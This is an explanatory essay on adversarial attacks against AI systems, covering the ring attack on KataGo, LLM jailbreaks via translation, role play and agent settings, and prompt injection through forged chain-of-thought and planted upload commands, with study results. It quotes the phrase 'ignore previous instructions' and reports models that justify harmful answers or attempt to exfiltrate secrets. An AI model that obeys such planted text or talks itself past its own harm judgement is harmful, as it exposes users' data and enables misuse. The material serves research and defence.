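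This attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware. More search helps KataGo. In eight of ten lost positions that the team examined, it found a winning move at 500,000 visits. But the attack had also learned to set traps that take longer to play out. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

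KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like following the stones in each direction and adding up the empty points and safe spaces until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the count goes wrong. The team's measurements fit the idea that the fault is specific to rings. They compared a ring with a position in which one different stone broke it. The network's internal activity was similar in both until one layer, where it diverged sharply in a few channels.

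### A winning program that loses to beginners

The attacking program is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The team put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, almost entirely by exploiting one thing that KataGo gets wrong.

A person can learn the strategy too. The team's Go expert studied the program's games and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else had built. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which put nine extra stones on the board before play began. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

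A player who knew the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win, and a match in July 2026 shows how large a concession that was. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, faced KataGo without, as far as is known, using the attack. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received two stones and extra time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The Korean journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin won narrowly, losing the first game heavily before winning the next two.

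Other Go programs have the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the attacking program was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Human players did much better and have since used rings to beat several other top programs. As with images, an attacker can find a weakness in a system that is open to inspection and use it against one that is not.

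### Three attempts to repair it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to close a known gap that anybody can explain to a beginner. It tested each one by training a new program to attack the defended program.

KataGo's developer had adopted the first. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions with rings in them, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working, but new versions of it still worked, and one new attack used no ring at all. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and cannot capture one in return because a rule against repeating positions forbids it. The input to KataGo's network includes the moves forbidden by that rule, which makes the blunder harder to explain.

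For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attack, then trained a new attack against the result. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attacks but lost to the ninth, which the researchers trained against it afterwards. It also lost to attacks from outside this process. The training also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used the same amount of search.

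For the third, the team replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained one from scratch to roughly the level of the best humans, but it also misjudged rings. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attack, which had never played against a vision transformer.

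| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's training compute, as share of the program's | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attack | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
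| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attack | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attack | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attack | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Most of the attacker's compute in the last row went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took less compute than training the transformer had. The defences did help somewhat. No attack on a defended program matched the original attack's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits, and one of the attacks that used less compute almost never won when the program searched more.

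The defended programs seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general concept of a ring. The later attacks varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice these differences, and they do not change the right reply. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard of "human robustness", which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, allowed to take over at well-chosen moments, would reliably do much better. They estimate that an amateur could answer these attacks correctly almost every time, so none of the defended programs met the standard.

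Each known attack took relatively little computation to block. In the arms race, the nine rounds of defence used 282 days of processing on a single graphics chip, while the nine rounds of attack used 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues infer that training on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the vulnerability completely, if the attacks can be generated with less computation.

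Their results also give reason to be cautious about claims of success. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and cuts the average probability of falling to the original ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a real improvement, but the test used only the old attack, against which KataGo's first defence did even better, and left newly designed attacks to future work.

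KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The earlier networks were also strong despite their weakness with circular groups, so stronger play is not evidence that the weakness is gone. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the difficulties for Go programs.

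### How far the Go result carries

KataGo had exploitable gaps even though it played Go far above human level, so becoming very good does not by itself guarantee that a system will lose such gaps. The conditions also favoured losing them, because opponents could only make legal moves and KataGo trained entirely on games against an opponent that was trying to win.

The Go program trained only against itself. With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the blind spot, because a program that never builds rings against itself gets no practice at judging them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found a similar problem outside Go, in a game for two agents that cannot see each other's positions. One agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses,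 because it relied on both players circling each other clockwise. Language models may not have the same problem, since they get more varied practice by learning from the writing and behaviour of millions of people.

Greater skill did make KataGo harder to beat. The study by Wang and colleagues includes a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that network lost every game to a program that placed stones at random, mostly because of the passing fault. The strongest network at the time lost at most 45% of its games to such crude opponents, and with even four search visits per move it was largely safe from them. Training had removed the faults that anyone might stumble on but left one that players had not exploited in more than two years of heavy public use. As the taxi-map arithmetic would predict, the adversary had to search longer but could do the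 same damage once it found the fault.

The adversary also had unlimited practice against a frozen copy of its opponent, and the ring attack took more than 2,200 days of processing on one chip. Anyone who downloads a model can practise this way, but a company that serves its model over the internet can notice a customer who keeps losing strange games, and can change the model in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update during an attack, which are still untried. Such defences would do less against the Go expert, who needed only the records of someone else's games.

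Errors in Go are also unusually useful to an adversary, because one player's loss is the other's win and any sufficiently bad blunder loses the game. KataGo could not stop and request help, though it would have had no reason to when it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%.

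## Safety rules that cover fewer situations than the model's skills: jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets past the training that should have made a language model refuse, and it usually leaves the model's skill at chemistry or programming intact. KataGo, in contrast, lost to a beginner-level program because its skill at Go failed in one kind of position.

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge and varied collection of text, and picks up languages, file formats and whole subjects. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

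Wei and colleagues called one of them competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless by itself, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests with this trick, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting and 3% with no trick.

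The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's skills extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, first in plain English and then in a language that was common enough in pretraining for the model to understand but absent from safety training. The model can still follow instructions and use its knowledge of locks and alarms in the second language, but its habit of refusing does not carry over, because it learned to refuse from examples that looked different. Its account of which requests are harmful therefore has a gap. Vafa and colleagues' compression test revealed a similar inconsistency in the Manhattan networks.

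Wei and colleagues tried about 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from the developers' own safety testing. The models should have been well prepared for these requests, but for every request at least one method worked on each model. On 317 new requests, an attacker who tried only the three best methods would have succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Claude refused all the role-play attacks, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time, and even refused a harmless request phrased as role play. Its developer had apparently trained it specifically against role play. As with KataGo and the rings, this training blocked the known attack, but other attacks still worked.

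They argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, whatever the model's size. A larger model also learns more languages and formats, including encoded text that a weaker one cannot read, so safety training has more to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Translating the request

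Translation is a clean test of mismatched generalisation because it changes the form of a request but not its meaning. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection into 12 languages. They gave the translated requests to GPT-4, translated its responses back into English and labelled the responses by hand. Four of the languages were low-resource, meaning that little training text is available in them.

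| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who tries all four. The same measure was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

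GPT-4 refused even less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but Hmong would have been less useful to an attacker. Two-thirds of the Hmong responses were unclear, and in languages like this GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. Zulu probably worked best because GPT-4 understood it well enough to answer, but its safety training hardly covered the language.

OpenAI may already have blocked some older attacks by the time of this experiment. The trick with the cheerful opening worked on only 2.5% of the AdvBench requests. Translating the requests required no such trick and cost about two cents per thousand characters.

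Later tests change the models or the requests, so none is an exact rerun. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three small open models on 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in well-resourced languages, but 97% in Zulu and 98% in Scottish Gaelic. These figures look worse than GPT-4's partly because the study counted any response that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker, and its filter for incoherent responses would not have removed off-topic ones. Counted the same way, GPT-4's figure for Zulu in 2023 would have been 83%.

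For stronger models, the nearest equivalent is by Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*. They had native speakers correct machine translations of 100 harmful requests from another public collection, JailbreakBench, into seven African languages. Zulu was not among them, but its close relative Xhosa was. They also separated harmful answers from responses that missed the point. The African figures below are averages over the seven languages:

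| Model | Answered, English | Answered, African languages | Answered, worst language | Missed the point, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 22% (Amharic) | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 8% (Yoruba) | 4% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 19% | 30% (Yoruba) | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 58% (Yoruba) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 14% (Igbo) | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 10% (Xhosa) | 8% |

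For a single translated request, this gap has nearly disappeared in the best models but remains in Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. The figures are approximate because an AI judge labelled the responses, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators only 65% of the time.

Akinode and colleagues also rewrote the requests to fit African settings, for example by naming local school examinations. In English, GPT-5.2 answered 7% of the rewritten requests, up from 1% of the originals, and Opus 4.8 answered 11%, up from 2%. For these two models, an unfamiliar setting mattered more than an unfamiliar language. However, some of the rewritten requests may have been less plainly harmful than the originals, since the two sets were not exact equivalents.

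Attackers who hold a conversation over several turns do much better than those who send a single request. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested commercial models with multi-turn conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time and human testers 75.8%. They attribute the lower success rate of the automated attacks to poor automatic translations.

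### The same model in a browser

Requests in English can also fall outside the situations that safety training covers. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, three times each. The model refused all 30 times as a chatbot. When it acted as a web agent, using a browser on imitation websites, it refused outright only 16 times and carried out the task 10 times.

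To find out why, the team turned the chatbot into the agent one part at a time:

- They put the user's goal into the system prompt, where a chatbot normally has only general guidelines. Outright refusals fell from 30 to 28.
- They had the model choose its actions one step at a time. Refusals fell to 22. When the model planned all its actions in advance instead, they fell only to 25.
- They let it see web pages and the record of its own earlier actions. Refusals fell to 16.

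The parts worked in combination. Giving the model a menu of actions made no difference when the goal was only in the user's message. The agent software also paraphrased the user's goal before passing it on, sometimes in milder terms. Turning off the paraphrasing brought refusals back up from 16 to 20.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that a goal in the system prompt is unlike anything in safety training, and that a model choosing which button to press next may fail to account for the purpose of the whole sequence. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment shows only which parts matter, and its sample is small. The evidence for the first step rests on two runs out of 30, and repeating one request three times provides less evidence than testing three different requests.

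The team then tested the agent on real websites. It refused outright only 3 times in 30, but completed the harmful task only once, because real pages were too complicated for it. Compared with the earlier setting, the agent was easier to steer toward harmful tasks but much less able to complete them, so it did less harm. That protection lasts only until agents learn to handle real pages.

Later, larger studies found the same difference between chat and action. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format but only 3% of the same requests in agent format. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) followed up only the requests that five open models had refused in chat. Once they had tools, the models took an unsafe action on between 11% and 54% of those requests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, and recorded runs in which a model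 refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even with extra safety instructions in the prompt.

Such comparisons can overstate how safe the chatbot was. A model without an email account may decline to send a threat because it cannot send anything. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a response as a refusal only if the model objects to the harm.

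### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model that could recognise harm in every language, setting and format could still be jailbroken. The trick with the cheerful opening works on requests in plain English that the model otherwise refuses. It exploits a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, so it can work even if the model isn't wrong about anything.

Researchers can now partly check whether a jailbroken model has recognised the harm. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harm signal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one such signal for harm and a different one for refusal. To test the distinction, they asked models whether a harmless request,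 such as one about baking a cake, could cause harm. Artificially raising the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, but raising the refusal signal generally did not.

Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low but the harm signal stayed high. The harm signal could therefore be used to detect jailbreaks. On one model, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter.

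Other jailbreaks do hide the harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of attack on two small open models:

- Asking the model to play a character without rules left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal.
- Rewording the request to sound innocent lowered the harm signal.
- Disguising the request as computer code lowered both.

In all three cases, the harm signal at least partly returned while the model was writing its answer, but by then the model was already complying. The two signals do not fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. The refusal signal was higher for the reworded requests, but the model still answered them. An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), also found that the attacks that lowered the harm signal most were not the most successful.

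Ifebi and colleagues' translated requests show both kinds of failure. In Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, a simple statistical test on the models' internal numbers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the test did little better than chance in the models' later layers. Models this small may not have understood those requests, so some of the apparent jailbreaks may have been confused replies.

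Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide more direct evidence. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave such models 2,000 harmful requests from a jailbreak collection and used another model to check whether the written reasoning identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the reasoning identified the risk but then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

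This can happen without an attacker. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that had received extra training in mathematics or programming. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of plainly harmful requests. Afterwards they did so for 60% to 95%, although they still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. In one case, a model asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training brought its refusal rate back above 95%. Because the examples were so few and the model could already recognise harmful requests, they more likely taught it to act on what it knew than to tell what is harmful.

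Better knowledge of the world would therefore leave many of these failures in place, though perhaps not all. Mao and colleagues sorted the cases in which a model overrode its own judgement. In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the model added a warning and answered anyway, which requires no false belief. In 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance as a student's question. This is a mistake about the user, which a model might avoid if it better recognized what it did and did not know about them.

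## Not knowing who is speaking: prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model mistakes a stranger's words for its user's. This is a more basic error than misjudging the user's motives, because a model can misjudge motives and still correctly identify which words the user wrote.

The mistake is possible because a language model receives its input as one long string of text, even though a chat window shows separate turns. The string contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the web pages and files the model has opened, its earlier answers and, in a reasoning model, its written thinking. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information.

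Software separates the parts with tags, short markers that show where each part begins and its role, meaning the kind of source it came from. Outsiders normally cannot forge a tag. If someone types one into a chat window, the provider's software turns it into ordinary characters, which the model reads differently from the real marker. An attacker who controls a web page can choose every word on it, but the page still reaches the model tagged as tool output.

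### Roles and authority

Roles determine whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks them in this order:

| Role | Source of the text | Authority of its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Override developers and users |
| Developer | The business that built the application | Override users |
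| User | The person using the application | Apply unless they conflict with the rows above |
| Tool | Web pages, files and the output of programs | None |
| Assistant | The model's own earlier messages | None |

Text from a tool has no authority unless someone with higher authority grants it, for example when a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps in a file. The model's own messages have no authority either. But a reasoning model has to trust its earlier conclusions enough to act on them, or reasoning would be pointless, so an attacker who could pass text off as the model's reasoning would benefit from that trust.

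Developers added these roles piecemeal. In 2020, GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and people got answers from it by typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant" into the prompt. ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with tags in 2022, and developers later added tags for tool output and reasoning.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Later that year, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro described goal hijacking in GPT-3, where text that a user enters replaces the task in the developer's prompt. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text. The attacker needs no access to the application, and the victim is the application's user.

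### Measuring which role a text seems to have

A model can resist a planted command in two ways. It may register that the command is inside tool output, which has no authority, or it may recognise the wording from attacks in its training. The first defence works against any wording, but the second fails when an attacker finds new wording. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internals of models to see whether they have the first defence.

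They built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one inside the tags for each role. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the numbers that represented each token (a word or piece of a word). Then they trained a probe to work out from those numbers which tag surrounded the token. The five copies had identical wording, so the probe could learn only what the tags themselves did to the numbers. Its output for a token t is a set of probabilities, one of which is

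reasoning score(t) = P(reasoning tag | hₜ),

where hₜ is the list of numbers for that token. The user score and the scores for the other roles work in the same way.

The researchers tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. They then removed every tag, which should have made the scores meaningless, but the reasoning still had a reasoning score of 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning again had a reasoning score of 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

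Since the probes had learned only the effect of tags, text that sounds like reasoning must change the model's internal numbers in much the same way as the reasoning tag does, and more strongly. Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion for this tendency to identify who wrote a text from how it sounds rather than from the channel it came through. It could easily develop in training, where tags and style almost always agree. Style, like the invisible patterns that image classifiers rely on, is a reliable cue unless someone forges it.

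The team repeated the tomato test with 200 conversations and four open models from three developers. They moved real users' words from user tags into tool tags, as happens in an indirect injection. If the models had relied on the tags, the user score would have dropped to about zero. Instead, scores that had ranged from 84% to nearly 100% across the models fell only to between 76% and 88%.

For application developers, the position of text may matter as much as its style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input had a system score close to 100%, but a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. This may help explain why models often ignore system instructions that conflict with a user's. In 160 such conflicts, the ratio of system score to user score was a better predictor than text length of which instruction the model would follow,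 though far from a perfect one.

Role confusion can also do harm without an attacker. In their summary of the paper, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. An agent that needs its user's permission to delete a file could mistake its own text for that permission.

### Forging a model's reasoning

The team devised an attack called chain-of-thought forgery to test whether attackers can exploit role confusion. A second language model writes a paragraph that imitates the target model's style of reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker adds this paragraph to the request, sends both as an ordinary user message, and makes only one attempt.

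The researchers tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a public collection. Without the forgery, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three sizes of GPT-5 complied with 17% to 52%. The attack also worked on three Chinese models, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, with success rates of 74% to 92%.

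The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with a plausible justification succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 60% for those with an absurd one, such as the user owning a lucky coin. A model that evaluated the text as a stranger's claim should have rejected the absurd version far more often.

The same trick worked on agents. The team asked models to summarise 100 Wikipedia pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and keys. With the command alone, models attempted the upload in at most 2% of cases, except for gpt-oss-20b, which attempted it in 26%. When forged reasoning accompanied the command, every model attempted the upload in 56% to 70% of cases. An attempt counted as a success even if the upload failed, so these figures measure how easily the models were steered, not how often the files were uploaded.

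### What the experiments establish about the cause

The researchers next had a language model reword each forgery in plain prose with the same argument. Average success across the six models fell from 61% to 10%. They also made smaller changes one at a time and measured the reasoning score in gpt-oss-20b:

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
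| Different pronouns in place of "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| One typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped fragments turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewording | 20% | 10% |

The paper also attributes the success rates in this table to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last rates match the averages across six models rather than the rate above 80% that the paper reports elsewhere for gpt-oss-20b. The order of the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

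These tests establish that a forgery works because of its style and not its argument, but they don't quite establish that the model mistakes the forgery for its own reasoning. The rewording also removed the terminology of a policy document, and OpenAI had trained several of these models to consult its safety policies in their reasoning. A model might give extra weight to any text that reads like such a policy, whatever source it attributes the text to.

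Ye and colleagues also ranked 626 forgeries by reasoning score and found that success rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the ranking largely separates the 313 original forgeries, which scored 79% on average, from the 313 reworded ones, which scored 29%. Those two sets already had very different success rates.

The experiment with ordinary agent injections is more informative. The team placed the same command to upload a secret file in 212 different frames. Some frames said the user had written the command, some imitated the chat format of another company's model, and some contained only filler. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's user score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Frames that claimed to come from the user were 24% of all frames but made up the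 entire top 5% by user score. The model thus treated an attacker's unsupported claim that the user wrote the command as evidence that the user had written it.

The user score predicted success even among frames that claimed the same role, so it reflected more than the role the attacker had claimed. In the paper's regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

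However, the researchers changed only the text. A frame that makes a command sound more like a user's could also make it more noticeable or urgent, and the model may obey for that reason instead. A direct test would keep the text fixed and artificially lower the user score, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues did with a model's harm signal, to see whether the agent then ignored the command. Without that test, role confusion is a very good predictor of these attacks and a likely but unproven cause.

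The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The researchers could not probe GPT-5 or o4-mini because OpenAI does not release their internal numbers. They probed four open models but linked the scores to attack success in only one, gpt-oss-20b, whose roles are unusually easy to tell apart with this kind of probe. The paper's targets include no Claude or Gemini models, though two of the researchers have since told MIT Technology Review that they saw similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*).

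### Perceiving an injection and obeying it

An independent test supports the link between role scores and attack success, but suggests that other signals predict success better. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and measured how much planted commands resembled system text. They reported the chance that a random attack would score higher than a random harmless text, where 50% is guessing. For Qwen, this was 82% for successful attacks and 63% for failed ones. For Gemma, the gap was small, at 80% and 76%. A rival method, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's task to the planted text, reached 95% for Qwen and 89% for Gemma on successful attacks.

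They also tested a detector that its developers had trained simply to notice injections. It was better at spotting failed attacks than successful ones, possibly because a blatant injection is easy both to notice and to reject.

There is stronger evidence that models have some internal information about the source of a command. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The probes worked on all eight open models tested, from a very small one to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, and on kinds of attack absent from their training data. They ranked a turn with an injection above one without it at least 93% of the time. One of the eight models was gpt-oss-20b, which readily confuses roles but still carries clear internal signs of an injection.

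These signs could in principle reflect only suspicious wording, but the team also had a small model, Qwen3-8B, choose between paired statements about its situation. One statement was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. The model's preference for this statement distinguished turns with injections from turns without them almost as well as the probe did. To make that choice, the model needed to register both that there was a directive and that it came from a tool, which is most of what it needs to know to ignore the directive.

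Qwen3-8B still obeyed 47% of the injections in a set of difficult cases. When the team inserted a short piece of reasoning about injections each time the probe detected one, the rate fell to 3%. The planted text and its tags had not changed, so the model must already have had enough information to resist but failed to use it. The harm signal in jailbroken models similarly showed that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it.

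The two sets of findings are compatible. A model's internal numbers can encode that a command came from a web page and still represent the command much as they would a user's. Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in these internal numbers. They trained their probes only on neutral text, which shows one way in which a tag affects the numbers, and the true source may also be encoded elsewhere in them. Their evidence shows that style strongly influences how the model treats a text, but not that the model has lost the information about where the text came from.

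### A permanent flaw or a training problem

Charles Ye told MIT Technology Review that the problem may be "fundamentally unsolvable". According to the magazine, the researchers think no amount of training will fully fix it, because training only adds to a list of known attacks and no list is complete. Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models cannot keep privileged and untrusted text apart. The paper itself is more cautious and leaves open how training and design could produce a clean separation.

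Others are pessimistic because the model receives everything as a single stream of text. The security researcher Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so that people could operate the switches by whistling. The weakness lasted until AT&T gave the control signals their own channel in the 1980s. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, wrote that no existing AI agent was secure against prompt injection. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), which reports an attack that stole users' chats, concludes that developers can build guardrails around the root cause but cannot remove it.

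The comparison with telephones is imperfect. A switch could not distinguish a whistle from a genuine signal because they were the same sound. A language model's input, however, includes tags that show who is speaking and that an attacker cannot normally forge. Models have learned to rely too heavily on other cues, but that learned behavior can change. Separating commands from data would be the closest equivalent to AT&T's repair, but training might also fix the problem while both remain in a single stream.

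Training has helped against forged reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models so that they could learn from the attacks. An early version discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which closely resemble the forgeries of Ye and colleagues. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026. OpenAI found that the newer model had not become safer only by refusing more requests or by losing ability. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to inject, though perhaps not hard enough for highly sensitive uses.

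Ye and colleagues accept that the best closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but they think these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning when it sounds odd, rather than to check the tags. If so, the defence makes a model's real reasoning less useful, both to the model and to people who read it to find out why the model acted. Similarly, a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will refuse some that its user really made.

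This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody outside the companies can run role probes on closed models. OpenAI could test it by measuring the reasoning score of forged reasoning in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A large drop would suggest that training taught the newer model to tell its own reasoning from someone else's. If the score stayed high while the attacks failed, the model would have learned to reject a familiar style of forgery, and a new style might still work, as new ring attacks did against KataGo.

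A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each forgery had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer might accept that risk for a chatbot that could only give bad advice, but a single failure by an agent with access to a company's passwords could expose them.

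Reading every tag correctly would not make an agent safe either. When a user asks it to deal with whatever a client's email requests, the user has given the email some authority, and the agent has to judge how much. A web page can also mislead an agent without giving it commands. An agent that ignores every command on a shop's page may still believe a false statement there that the cheapest printer has sold out.

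## Not knowing what is really going on: false stories and staged situations

A locksmith who lets a burglar into a house because the burglar claims to live there knows that burglary is wrong and is mistaken only about whose house it is. An adversary can mislead an AI system in a similar way, by telling a story that makes a harmful act look legitimate or by splitting the act into parts that each look harmless. These attacks don't need a jailbreak, because the system applies its rules correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. They don't need role confusion either, since a model may correctly identify the story as coming from its user and still treat it as true.

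### The drive-through worker

Raghavan and Schneier think language models fall for such stories because they lack a grasp of context that even overworked people have. In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), they imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse. People weigh what Raghavan and Schneier call perceptual context (what they see and hear), relational context (who is asking) and normative context (what is appropriate in their role). People also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something seems off.

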